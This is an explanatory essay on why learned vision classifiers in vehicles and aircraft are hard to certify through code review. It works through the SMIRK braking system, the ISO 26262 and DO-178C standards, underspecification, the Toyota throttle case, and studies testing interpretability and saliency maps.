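# Why learned computer vision in vehicles and aircraft is hard to certify by code review

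## Learned vision in vehicles and aircraft, and what certification asks

Computer vision software extracts information from camera images. Cars use it to find lane markings, road signs, other vehicles and people. Drones and aircraft can use it to work out where they are and to spot obstacles, for instance while taxiing. Programmers used to write the recognition rules by hand. Most current systems instead contain a classifier, a function that takes an image, or part of one, and returns a label such as "pedestrian". Engineers create this function by training a neural network on many labelled examples.

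Such a system must also meet safety rules before it can be used on a road or in the air, and certification is the finding, by an authority or an assessor, that it does. Much of the evidence for software has long come from code review, in which people read the source code and compare it with its requirements and a set of coding rules. Reviewers have little to check in a trained classifier, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no person wrote. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research literature, held workshops with Swedish car-industry experts, and concluded that source code review does not apply to neural networks of this kind.

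### A pedestrian detector that works the brakes

Pedestrian emergency braking is a small-scale example of the problem. The car brakes by itself if someone is in its path and the driver has not reacted. In May 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued FMVSS 127, a standard that requires this function on new cars and light trucks. The system must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at up to 45 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light.

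Researchers have had few complete systems of this sort to study, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an open one, SMIRK, described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a simulator. Its operational domain, the set of conditions in which it has to work, is limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its main requirement is that the car shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

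A vision pipeline generally runs from the camera through image processing, detection, classification and tracking to the part that decides how the vehicle moves. In SMIRK, a radar does the tracking and triggers the rest. When the radar picks up an object, a short piece of ordinary code calculates the time to collision, roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. If the result is less than four seconds, another piece of code passes the latest camera image, 752 by 480 pixels, to the pedestrian detector; otherwise, nothing further happens.

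The detector is a trained neural network, a small version of the widely used YOLO ("You Only Look Once") design, which detects and classifies objects in one pass. It divides the image into a grid, draws boxes around possible people and gives each box a confidence score. A box that scores above 0.448 counts as a pedestrian. The image then goes to a second trained network, which checks for images unlike those in the training set. This network compresses the image to 1,024 numbers and rebuilds it from them. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the image counts as unfamiliar and the car does not brake. Otherwise, the system runs some hand-written sanity checks, such as rejecting a pedestrian who appears to be in mid-air. If the combined confidence is high enough, the brake code applies full braking.

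All told, SMIRK has five components that people wrote in Python and two that came out of training.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour image of the size SMIRK uses has 752 × 480 × 3 values, a little over a million. A classifier is a function f(x; θ) that maps such a list to a label. Here x is the image and θ is the network's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its output for each input. SMIRK's detector has 191 layers of arithmetic and about 7.5 million parameters.

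Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, describe how engineers arrive at such a function. They pick an architecture, which is the form of f with the numbers left blank. An algorithm then fills in the numbers so as to make the error on a collection of labelled examples as small as it can. For n images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, training looks for the θ that minimises

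(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where the loss L measures how wrong a single answer is. SMIRK uses a common loss called cross-entropy. Where there really is a pedestrian, the loss is −ln(s), with s the network's score, so a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. Where there is none, the loss is −ln(1−s). The algorithm takes a batch of eight images, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would lower the loss, shifts all the parameters a little, and moves on to the next batch. SMIRK's developers ran through their training images ten times. None of the 7.5 million values was anybody's choice.

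Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe a classifier as a map on which every possible image is a point and borders separate regions such as "stop sign" and "yield sign". Training on a finite sample of images puts these borders approximately where they belong.

Engineers have to test a network's accuracy on images that played no part in its training. A network with millions of parameters can do well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities, so a high score on them is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled images and measure test accuracy, the fraction of these that the classifier gets right. SMIRK's developers trained on three simulated people (a casually dressed man, a woman in business casual and a businessman) and kept others for the final check, including a child and a construction worker. Engineers from a company that had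 taken no part in the training ran that check. The targets included 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres.

Those targets apply to single frames. The camera delivers ten frames a second, so the detector can miss a pedestrian in one frame and still detect them in another. A separate requirement covers runs of five frames. In 99% of these runs, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame.

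Test accuracy also depends on the test images as much as on the classifier. A network trained on carefully chosen photographs may score well on similar ones and badly on casual phone snapshots. The child figure held back from SMIRK's training data was new to the network, but the same simulator rendered it under the same overhead sun as the training images.

### How bad a failure would be, and how rare it must be

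Certification is meant to establish whether a system's risks are low enough before people depend on it. An aircraft cannot enter service until its manufacturer holds a type certificate from the authorities. *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2020) explains that the accepted route is to follow recognised standards and document in detail that one has done so. American car makers instead declare compliance themselves. According to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, one of NHTSA's stated reasons for the braking delay was that makers might be unable to certify their vehicles in time and so be unable to sell them.

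The two most important standards for software are ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft. ISO 26262 covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems from development to decommissioning. DO-178C requires developers to show that their software does what its requirements state and nothing else.

Both grade software by integrity level, which is the rigour required of developers and depends on how bad a failure would be. For cars, analysts combine the severity of the outcome, the chance of being in the situation and the driver's ability to keep control. They then assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. SMIRK's analysts found two hazards in the pedestrian detector. It may miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It may also make the car brake hard when nothing is ahead, which can also be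 fatal, and the driver has no chance to intervene. NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead, some of which came to a full stop in the travel lane.

Aircraft software has levels from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, up to A, where it could be catastrophic. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aeroplanes, gives a parallel scale of probabilities for the aircraft's systems.

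| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

The figure in the last row, one in a billion, goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking this by adding up every hazard was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of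 the limit, 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The inputs were rough, and the FAA defends the number mainly by arguing that aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe. It also says that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen, and that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe.

Designers reach such figures by combining parts. Boniol and colleagues analyse a camera-based system that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position. An undetected position error could cause a collision with a vehicle or a person, so they class it as hazardous and allow it a probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assume that the motion-tracking and object-recognition parts may each produce an undetected error with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour, as long as no common cause can affect both. If the two are independent, the chance of both going wrong in the same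 hour is around 10⁻⁸.

This arithmetic suits parts that break at random, but a software error is a mistake in the requirements, design or code that is present from the first flight. The FAA notes that exhaustive tests and direct inspection can find such mistakes in simple systems. Complex systems have too many states to test, so applicants may rely on development assurance, which is disciplined control of how people specify, build and check the system, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. A level A program therefore comes with no measured failure rate of one in a billion hours, and testing could hardly supply one. Still, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports no commercial crash that anyone has attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, though that count would leave out crashes in which the software met requirements that were themselves wrong.

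Vision fits awkwardly into this scheme. Safety engineers traditionally deal with hardware failures and software bugs, but Boniol and colleagues point out that a vision system can go wrong without either, for example when an image is overexposed.

### Reliability, robustness, security and safety

Discussions of learned vision use these four words loosely, and arguments go astray as a result.

Reliability describes how often a system fails in normal use. For a braking system, one measure of reliability is how often it misses a pedestrian who steps into its path, such as one in every ten thousand.

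Robustness is about whether irrelevant changes matter. Suppose a detector finds a woman in a grey coat and loses her when she puts on a red one. It is not robust, even if red coats are so rare that the overall miss rate barely moves. (The software-engineering definition that Borg, Englund and colleagues quote is wider and takes in invalid inputs and stressful conditions of any kind.)

Security concerns whether someone can deliberately make the system fail. A prankster might design a poster with a pattern that makes passing cars brake. A low average failure rate does not prevent this, because the prankster chooses the input. Safety work often sets such attacks aside. SMIRK's developers gave security a low priority, and Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their proposed statistical certificate.

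Safety means that the risk of anyone getting hurt is acceptable. A car that brakes for a shadow has failed, but the failure is harmless on an empty road and can kill someone if a lorry is close behind.

### What lets people trust code they have read and tested

Confidence in reviews of ordinary software rests on four assumptions that reviewers rarely state. SMIRK's time-to-collision code is simple enough to illustrate all four.

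1. The text determines the behaviour. Whatever the program does with a distance and a speed, it does because of lines that someone can read, including the division and the comparison with four seconds.
2. People can understand the text part by part. A reviewer can check the division without thinking about the brakes, and later check the brake code without redoing the division.
3. There is a requirement to compare the text with. SMIRK's requirements give the threshold as four seconds, so a reviewer who found a five in the code would know it was wrong. Under DO-178C the requirements must be complete and explicit, and developers must be able to trace the source code back to them.
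4. The program treats similar inputs alike, except at boundaries the reviewer can see. Take an object 40 metres ahead. At a closing speed of 12 metres per second it is 3.3 seconds away, and at 12.1 the program does exactly the same thing with it. The treatment changes at 10 metres per second, and the line of code responsible is there to read. A tester can try a value on either side and take the rest of the range on trust.

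## What code review establishes, and where it stops

Code reviewers can establish only that a program agrees with the documents they compare it with, such as its requirements, design and coding rules. If the requirements call for braking too late, a program that brakes too late will pass review.

### Reading line by line, against a document

The strict form of review is inspection, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM and published in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). Fagan gave each participant a defined role and had teams sort errors by type so later inspections could look for the common ones. *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), IBM's manual on the method, left each site to set its own checklists, exit criteria (what must be true before code moves on) and criteria for a second inspection. Inspectors look for defects and leave repairs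 for later, which O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections* counts among the main differences from an ordinary review.

In *KV Software Engineering Kapitel 11*, lecture notes from the University of Zurich, Glinz (2004) says that code reviewers must prepare on their own, know the programming language and go through the code line by line. Glinz adds that an inspection only makes sense if there are clear documents to check the code against.

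A walk-through is looser. The programmer leads colleagues through the code, often by following one input from start to finish, and they ask questions along the way.

For aircraft software, DO-178C sets out what reviewers must check. At the higher levels it has six objectives for source code. SMIRK's time-to-collision code is car software, but it can show what each of them would mean:

- The code complies with the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from directly. It uses four seconds because the requirement gives four seconds.
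- It fits the software architecture, so it takes distance and speed from the radar component and passes its result to the component that the design names.
- Testers can verify it, which rules out structures that no test could exercise.
- It follows the coding standard.
- Every part of it traces to a low-level requirement.
- It is accurate and consistent. A reviewer would ask here what happens when the closing speed is zero and the program divides by it, how much memory the code needs, and how long it can take to run.

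Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that tracing must work in both directions. Reviewers trace from requirements to code to find missing functions, and from code back to requirements to find functions that nobody asked for. Some objectives must also be met "with independence", which Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* defines as verification by people who did not develop the item. The six source-code objectives do not apply at level D, the lowest level for which the standard sets any objectives, and this has helped some low-criticality networks gain approval.

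DO-178C mostly does not state why following it should make software safe enough. In a report for the FAA, NASA researchers tried to write down the reasoning that the standard contains or implies. Anyone who wants to replace code review for a trained network must therefore first work out what review contributes.

### Which techniques carry over

ISO 26262 names particular techniques, so one can check which of them work on a trained network. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) did this in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* for Part 6 of the standard, which covers software. Of the 75 techniques they counted, 34 apply to a single software unit and the rest to the architecture that connects the units. They assumed that people program the architecture and that one unit is a trained model, which is roughly how SMIRK works.

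Some of the 34 techniques carry over unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a box with inputs and outputs, as testing at boundary values does. Fault injection also carries over, although it reaches inside the box. Engineers can break links in a network or alter weights at random and observe the effect. Other techniques need adapting, and about 40% of the 34 do not apply at all. For example, the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose does not apply because a network has no variable names.

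The 40% figure is less serious than it sounds. Part 6 is heavily biased towards languages such as C, and Salay and colleagues point out that this bias also causes problems for programs in other mature styles, such as functional programming. Losing a rule about variable names does little harm where there are no variable names. They suggest that the standard should require the purpose of each technique, in this case clarity, without prescribing how to achieve it.

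Walk-through was classed as usable only if adapted, because people cannot follow a neural network as it stands.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) extends the analysis to every requirement in Part 6. It counts 83 methods rather than 75, though both reports use the 2011 edition of the standard. Eight of the methods are for verifying the design and implementation of a unit.

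| Method | What people do with ordinary code | Assessment for a trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk-through | Follow the code with its programmer | Needs a model that people can interpret |
| Inspection | Check the code line by line against documents | Needs a model that people can interpret |
| Semi-formal verification | Combine formal techniques with testing | Promising, for instance by searching for inputs that give wrong outputs |
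| Formal verification | Prove that the code meets its specification | Needs a proof that the model satisfies a partial specification; early proposals exist |
| Control flow analysis | Trace the order in which statements run | Specific to code, though a decision tree has a similar structure |
| Data flow analysis | Trace how values pass through the program | Specific to code, though a network has a similar structure |
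| Static code analysis | Look for faults without running the program | Possible with tools that check stated properties or explain outputs |
| Semantic code analysis | Translate the program into an equivalent form that tools can analyse | Possible, and does not depend on people interpreting the model |

People carry out walk-throughs and inspections by hand, so both depend on reviewers being able to interpret what they are reviewing. One person has to be able to explain what a step is for, and another has to be able to object. Salay and Czarnecki add that a written specification would help but is not essential. Everyone knows what pedestrians look like, so a reviewer could spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier without one. For example, a reviewer who could see that the classifier relied on the shadow at a person's feet would ask whether it worked on overcast days.

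The two researchers also estimated how many of the standard's methods remain usable. They gave each method a weight of two where the standard highly recommends it and one where it merely recommends it, then averaged the results over the four integrity levels. With a specification but no way of interpreting the model, 26% of the weighted verification methods remain usable, against 97% of the testing methods. In that case, engineers can still run a network and look at the results, but they lose most of the methods that involve examining how it works. In the opposite case, where people can interpret the model but have no specification, about half of each remains. These scores rest on the researchers' judgement of which methods apply, and they do not measure how many faults each method would find.

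Borg, Englund and Durán put the point more bluntly in a short contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), writing that a typical deep learning model "cannot be subjected to code reviews or tested exhaustively". The review by Borg and colleagues a year later said the same, but it cited the 2017 analysis by Salay and colleagues, who had said only that walk-through needs adapting. Borg had softened the wording by 2019, when his abstract in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) called source code reviews "not directly applicable" to deep networks. The evidence supports the softer wording. People cannot review a network until somebody finds a way to make it readable, and interpretability researchers are working on that.

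An assessor can normally follow a chain of references from a requirement, such as stopping for pedestrians, to the lines of code that meet it and the tests that exercise them. Borg's own concern was where this chain should end when a neural network detects the pedestrians. It could end at the code that calls the machine-learning library, the network's architecture, its weights, or particular training images. He suspects that assessors will want several of these.

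### A braking rule and two networks

The first of the four assumptions, that the text determines the behaviour, holds in a narrow sense for a trained network too. The parameters and the program that applies them together determine the output for every possible image. But people wrote only the program, which is a generic set of multiplications, additions and comparisons that could do a different task, such as sorting fruit, if given different parameters. Salay and colleagues similarly describe a network's layers as closer to a generic execution layer than to an implementation. A reviewer could pass the program on all six of DO-178C's source-code objectives without learning whether the car will detect a child.

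Reviewers cannot confirm that a pedestrian detector's learned parameters are correct, even if they treat them as data, because no document gives the right value for each one. DO-178C has a category for such data, the parameter data item, which is a file of values that affects what the software does without being part of the program. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes from the previous version, lists it among the new topics. Reviewers have to confirm that such a file is correct and complete. They can do so for a table of engine limits by checking it against a document that gives the right limit for each engine.

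A small example shows why nobody could write such a document. Let d be the distance to an object in metres and v the closing speed in metres per second. SMIRK's four-second threshold then amounts to this rule:

brake if d < 4v

A reviewer can check this against the requirement in a few seconds. A network can make the same decision with two hidden units, the small calculating elements between its inputs and its output. Each unit multiplies d and v by its weights and adds a constant, the bias. It passes on the result if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The network multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight, adds the two products to get a score, and brakes if the score is above zero.

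| | Weight on d | Weight on v | Bias | Outgoing weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A, unit 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Network A, unit 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | −2 |
| Network B, unit 1 | 10 | −40 | 30 | −0.2 |
| Network B, unit 2 | −10 | 40 | 20 | 0.3 |

An object is 40 metres ahead, and the car is closing on it at 12 metres per second. In network A, unit 1 gets −40 + 48 + 2 = 10 and unit 2 gets 40 − 48 + 3 = −5, which becomes zero. The score is 3 × 10 = 30, so the car brakes. At a closing speed of 9 metres per second, unit 1 gets −2, which becomes zero, and unit 2 gets 7. The score is −2 × 7 = −14, so the car does not brake.

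This works for every distance and speed. Write u for 4v − d, which is positive exactly when the rule says to brake. The score is then

3 · max(0, u + 2) − 2 · max(0, 3 − u)

This is zero when u is zero (6 − 6) and rises whenever u rises, so it is positive exactly when u is.

Network B is made by swapping network A's two units, then multiplying each unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten. The networks differ in all eight numbers in the table but give the same score for every input. At 40 metres and 12 metres per second, B's first unit gets 400 − 480 + 30 = −50, which becomes zero, and its second gets −400 + 480 + 20 = 100. The score is 0.3 × 100 = 30, the same as A's.

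The order of the units never mattered, because the network only adds up what they contribute. The rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c. For a whole layer, with outgoing weights aᵢ, incoming weights wᵢ and biases bᵢ,

Σ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ) = Σ (aᵢ / cᵢ) · ReLU(cᵢwᵢ · x + cᵢbᵢ)

for any positive numbers cᵢ that one likes to choose. A layer of 100 units can also be put in 100! different orders, a number with 158 digits. (Rescaling depends on ReLU or something similar. Reordering works with other kinds of unit too.)

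A reviewer cannot check the numbers in network B's table one at a time, as they would check lines of code, because whether each number is right depends on the others. The 30 in the third row fits the other numbers in that table, but it would be wrong among network A's.

Having many equivalent versions doesn't by itself make a text unreadable. Ordinary programs have countless equivalent versions too, since a programmer can rename every variable or replace d < 4v with d/v < 4. But whoever wrote each version had a reason for writing it that way, and usually left names and comments that reveal the reason. A patient reader could also recover the four-second rule from network B, because in both units the weight on v is four times the weight on d, with the opposite sign. That ratio is easy to see with two inputs, but SMIRK's detector has a million, and no requirement specifies which ratios to look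 for.

### The same recipe gives different classifiers

If reviewers cannot review the parameters, they may be able to review the process that produced them, since people wrote the training code, chose the images and set the targets for test accuracy. This would be a reasonable substitute if those choices determined what the classifier does.

For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies had the same code, images and settings, and differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order in which it gets the images. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost identical, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage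 points.

The researchers then ran the same copies on degraded images. On heavily pixelated ones, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, over twenty times the spread on ordinary images. A second group of 30 larger networks, already trained on a much bigger image collection, had a mean accuracy of 86.2% on ordinary images, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Their accuracy varied most on images with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points around a mean of 46.2%.

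D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many functions are consistent with the training procedure and meet the accuracy target, and chance determines which one training produces. These functions agree on images like those in the test set but differ on others.

On pixelated images, a ResNet-50 copy two standard deviations above the mean scores nearly ten points higher than one two standard deviations below it, and a reviewer cannot tell from the code or the test score which is which. The differences are not enormous, though, and on brightened images the spread was only 0.3 points. Every copy did badly on pixelated images, so testing a single copy would have revealed that weakness. The images were also photographs of everyday things rather than roads.

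A manufacturer can and should remove the randomness by fixing the seed and storing the resulting parameter file. The assessor then knows exactly which classifier will be in the car and can have it rebuilt, but knows no more than before about how it classifies a pixelated pedestrian.

When a programmer corrects one line, reviewers can read that line and the code that depends on it, and keep the rest of the earlier review. Retraining a network, however, can change every parameter at once. Salay and colleagues warn that two training runs may produce structurally distant networks even when those networks behave similarly, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

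### What reviewers can still find

A lot of ordinary code surrounds a classifier, and mistakes in it can ruin the output of a good network. Resizing is a well-documented example. Networks usually expect images of a fixed size, so the program has to shrink the camera images. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, compared the resizing functions in widely used software libraries and found that several, including those in OpenCV and PyTorch, by default left out the smoothing that should come before shrinking. They studied how image generators are scored and found that the choice of library changed the scores, but vehicle software can use the same functions.

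Suppose a program shrinks an image to a quarter of its width using bilinear interpolation, a common method, without smoothing the image first. For each group of four columns of pixels, it averages the middle two and ignores the outer two. A signpost two pixels wide that falls on the middle columns appears at full strength in the smaller image. If the car moves slightly, so that the post covers the last column of one group and the first column of the next, the post disappears before the image reaches the network.

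A reviewer can find this mismatch, though probably not by reading the line that calls the resizing function, which looks the same either way. The reviewer has to know that libraries resize images differently. Fagan's checklists suit this kind of error because a problem found by one team becomes a question for every later review: does the car resize images with the same function and settings as the training code did?

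Colour order belongs on the same list. OpenCV stores the colours of a pixel as blue, green, red, and most other software stores them as red, green, blue. If the training code uses one order and the car uses the other, the network receives images with red and blue swapped, so stop signs appear blue. Labels can also be mismatched. The network outputs a number, and a hand-written list maps that number to a word. If somebody adds "cyclist" at the top of the list in the training code but not in the car, every label after it is off by one.

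Training code is also worth reviewing, even though it does not determine which classifier training produces. Salay and Czarnecki would require an analysis of the training procedure. Their examples of faults include a camera mounted at a different angle on the car than during data collection, and a loss function that does not properly account for safety. SMIRK's loss penalises a missed pedestrian exactly as heavily as an equally confident false alarm, so a reviewer could ask whether the two mistakes are equally dangerous and whether anything else in the system makes up for the difference.

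How much code review can establish therefore depends on how much of a system engineers have left to training. Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers check at the start of each project whether they can specify a requirement completely, and program it if they can. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" passes this check because engineers can build it from radar or laser measurements and conventional signal processing, but "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" does not. End-to-end systems are at the other extreme, with a single network turning camera images directly into steering commands. Salay and colleagues advise against encouraging these systems under ISO 26262 because they lack the architecture of separate components that lets assessors understand a complex system one part at a time.

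### Did review ever show that ordinary code was reliable?

This comparison may make code review of ordinary software look more reliable than it is, because inspectors miss errors. In a trial at the insurance company Aetna that Fagan described, inspections found 82% of the errors that came to light in a program and left the rest for the testers. Levy and Perl cite the good safety record of certified aircraft software, but that record results from the whole process of requirements, reviews and tests, and nobody can say how much of it is due to review.

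An investigation of Toyota's throttle software shows why code review may not rule out a fault. After many complaints that Toyotas had accelerated without the driver intending it, NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle control. NASA's engineers analysed the software of a 2005 Camry, more than 280,000 lines, using automated tools, mathematical models and their own reading. In *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), they reported no evidence that the electronics had caused the large accelerations. They added that this lack of proof did not mean the electronics could not cause such an acceleration.

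Two years later Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer, testified for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about a 2005 Camry that had crashed and killed a passenger. Barr's team had also studied the source code and came to a much harsher view. Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41% of the space set aside for its stack, the memory a program uses for its work in progress. Barr's team calculated 94%, not counting functions that call themselves, which can use more. If the stack outgrows its space, it can overwrite other data. The team also found that a single task controlled the throttle and ran several of the fail-safes meant to catch throttle faults. If memory corruption stopped that task, the throttle could stay open while those fail-safes stopped too.

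The jury found Toyota liable. Barr was a paid witness for one side, and he could not show that this sequence of events had occurred in that car, because a fault of this kind may leave no trace. So the cause of the crash remains open after both his investigation and NASA's. How often the software would fail is also unknown, and neither team could have learned that from reading code.

So the objection is right about reliability, and it would be unfair to reject a neural network because nobody can calculate its failure rate from its weights.

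Barr could say exactly where he thought the first investigation had gone wrong. The 41% figure was too low because it left out some of the function calls, and another engineer with access to the code could count the calls and decide who was right. He could also propose a repair, which was to keep the fail-safes out of the task they were supposed to monitor. If a learned pedestrian detector misses a woman at dusk, engineers can reproduce the miss, collect more images of people at dusk and retrain the detector. But they can't identify which parameters were wrong, and a second team with the same file would have no way to check such a claim.

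## Reading a trained network instead of its code

Code reviewers can review a program one piece at a time because its programmers divided it into pieces with separate jobs. Training does not divide a network this way, but a network does have pieces, most obviously its units, also called neurons. If every unit had one recognisable job, such as detecting wheels, reviewers could label the units, examine how they connect, and review the network much as they review a program.

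### Ten photographs of wheels

The usual way to guess a unit's job is to run thousands of images through the network and look at the ones that give the unit its highest output. If the top ten all show wheels, the unit presumably detects wheels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this reasoning in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They first applied the usual method to a network trained on handwritten digits, using digits held back from training. The top digits for one unit all had a rounded stroke at the bottom, and those for another had a straight diagonal stroke.

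Then they replaced the single unit with a random mixture of units. Write φ(x) for the list of outputs that a layer produces for image x. To inspect the third unit, one ranks the images by the third number in the list. To inspect a random mixture, one picks a random weight for every unit and ranks the images by

v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

The digits that scored highest on random mixtures of a layer's outputs also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left, even though training had not set the mixtures' weights. The same was true of photographs in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaningful information seems to lie in a layer's outputs taken together, not in individual units.

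They judged the rows of images by eye, so this work can't show whether the rows for single units were slightly more consistent than those for mixtures. Another reason to expect units to matter more is that operations such as ReLU act on each unit separately. But the result still weakens the reviewer's inference. If a mixture that plays no part in the network can produce ten images of wheels, then ten such images for a particular unit are weak evidence that the network relies on that unit to detect wheels.

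### A car detector assembled from parts

The connections between units provide better evidence. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) traces the weights from layer to layer in InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, and describes "circuits", which are groups of connected units that together do something recognisable. One example is a car detector, which takes input from units in the previous layer that respond to car windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window unit are positive in the upper part of the area the detector covers and negative in the lower part, and the weights from the wheel unit are the reverse. The detector's output is therefore highest when windows appear above wheels.

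This comes close to code review. A reviewer can check the weights against common knowledge about cars, and can also predict from them that a car lying on its roof should get a lower score, which perhaps nobody intended. An engineer could test that prediction with a few photographs of overturned cars.

Other parts of the same network are much harder to read. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and a car detector that feeds into several units in the next layer that respond mainly to dogs. A reviewer who labelled those units "dog" would not know that they also carry information about cars. One explanation is that a network has more things to represent than it has units, so training packs several into each unit, which does little harm if they rarely appear together. But rare combinations do occur on roads. If one unit responded to both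 prams and traffic cones, its output would be ambiguous when somebody pushed a pram past roadworks.

Researchers now try to undo this packing with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a layer's outputs as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a mixture of units chosen by training rather than at random, and researchers hope each will stand for one thing. This fits the conclusion that single units are the wrong pieces to read. But people usually label a pattern by looking at the images that excite it most, so the warning about tidy rows still applies. The sum also only approximates the layer's outputs, so a reviewer of a braking system would have to show that whatever it left out did not matter.

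### Heat maps

Many tools for inspecting vision networks are less ambitious and explain one decision about one image. A saliency map colours each pixel by how much it mattered. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where S is the score for a label such as "pedestrian". It gives the rate at which the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Such a map might expose a pedestrian classifier that relied on shadows.

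In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map which explains a network should change when the network does. They replaced the weights of a trained ImageNet classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the maps after each step. By the end, the network could not have recognised any object, including the junco (a small bird) in one of the test photographs.

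The gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, stayed the same throughout. Integrated gradients adds up gradients while fading the image in from a blank one. The signs in its map, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, were soon scrambled, but the bird's shape was still easy to see.

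In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images so that the networks could only memorise them. The networks got over 95% of their training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using any network. Its output closely resembled the maps from the methods that had failed. Such maps may be persuasive because people expect a pedestrian detector to respond to a pedestrian's outline, which an edge detector also marks. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed.

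Some researchers now design the classifier itself to be easier to explain. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes one that gives explanations in terms of image patches. Its maps changed substantially when the researchers randomised its weights, which is an improvement on Guided Backprop. But this test only shows that a map depends on the network, and a reviewer needs to know whether people can use the map to find faults in the network.

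### Finding a fault that nobody has described

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with known faults to see whether explanations would reveal them. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child below the age of puberty, so the classifier learned to rely on the tag. Other classifiers learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a classifier as faulty if it assigned the associated label more than 85% of the time when they added the cue to an image.

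Saliency maps highlighted the tag when the image contained one, but they also highlighted it for sound classifiers that did not use it. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map showing reliance on the tag alone, with 1 for a perfect match. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for the faulty classifier and 0.76 for the sound one. None of the saliency methods reliably revealed the blur.

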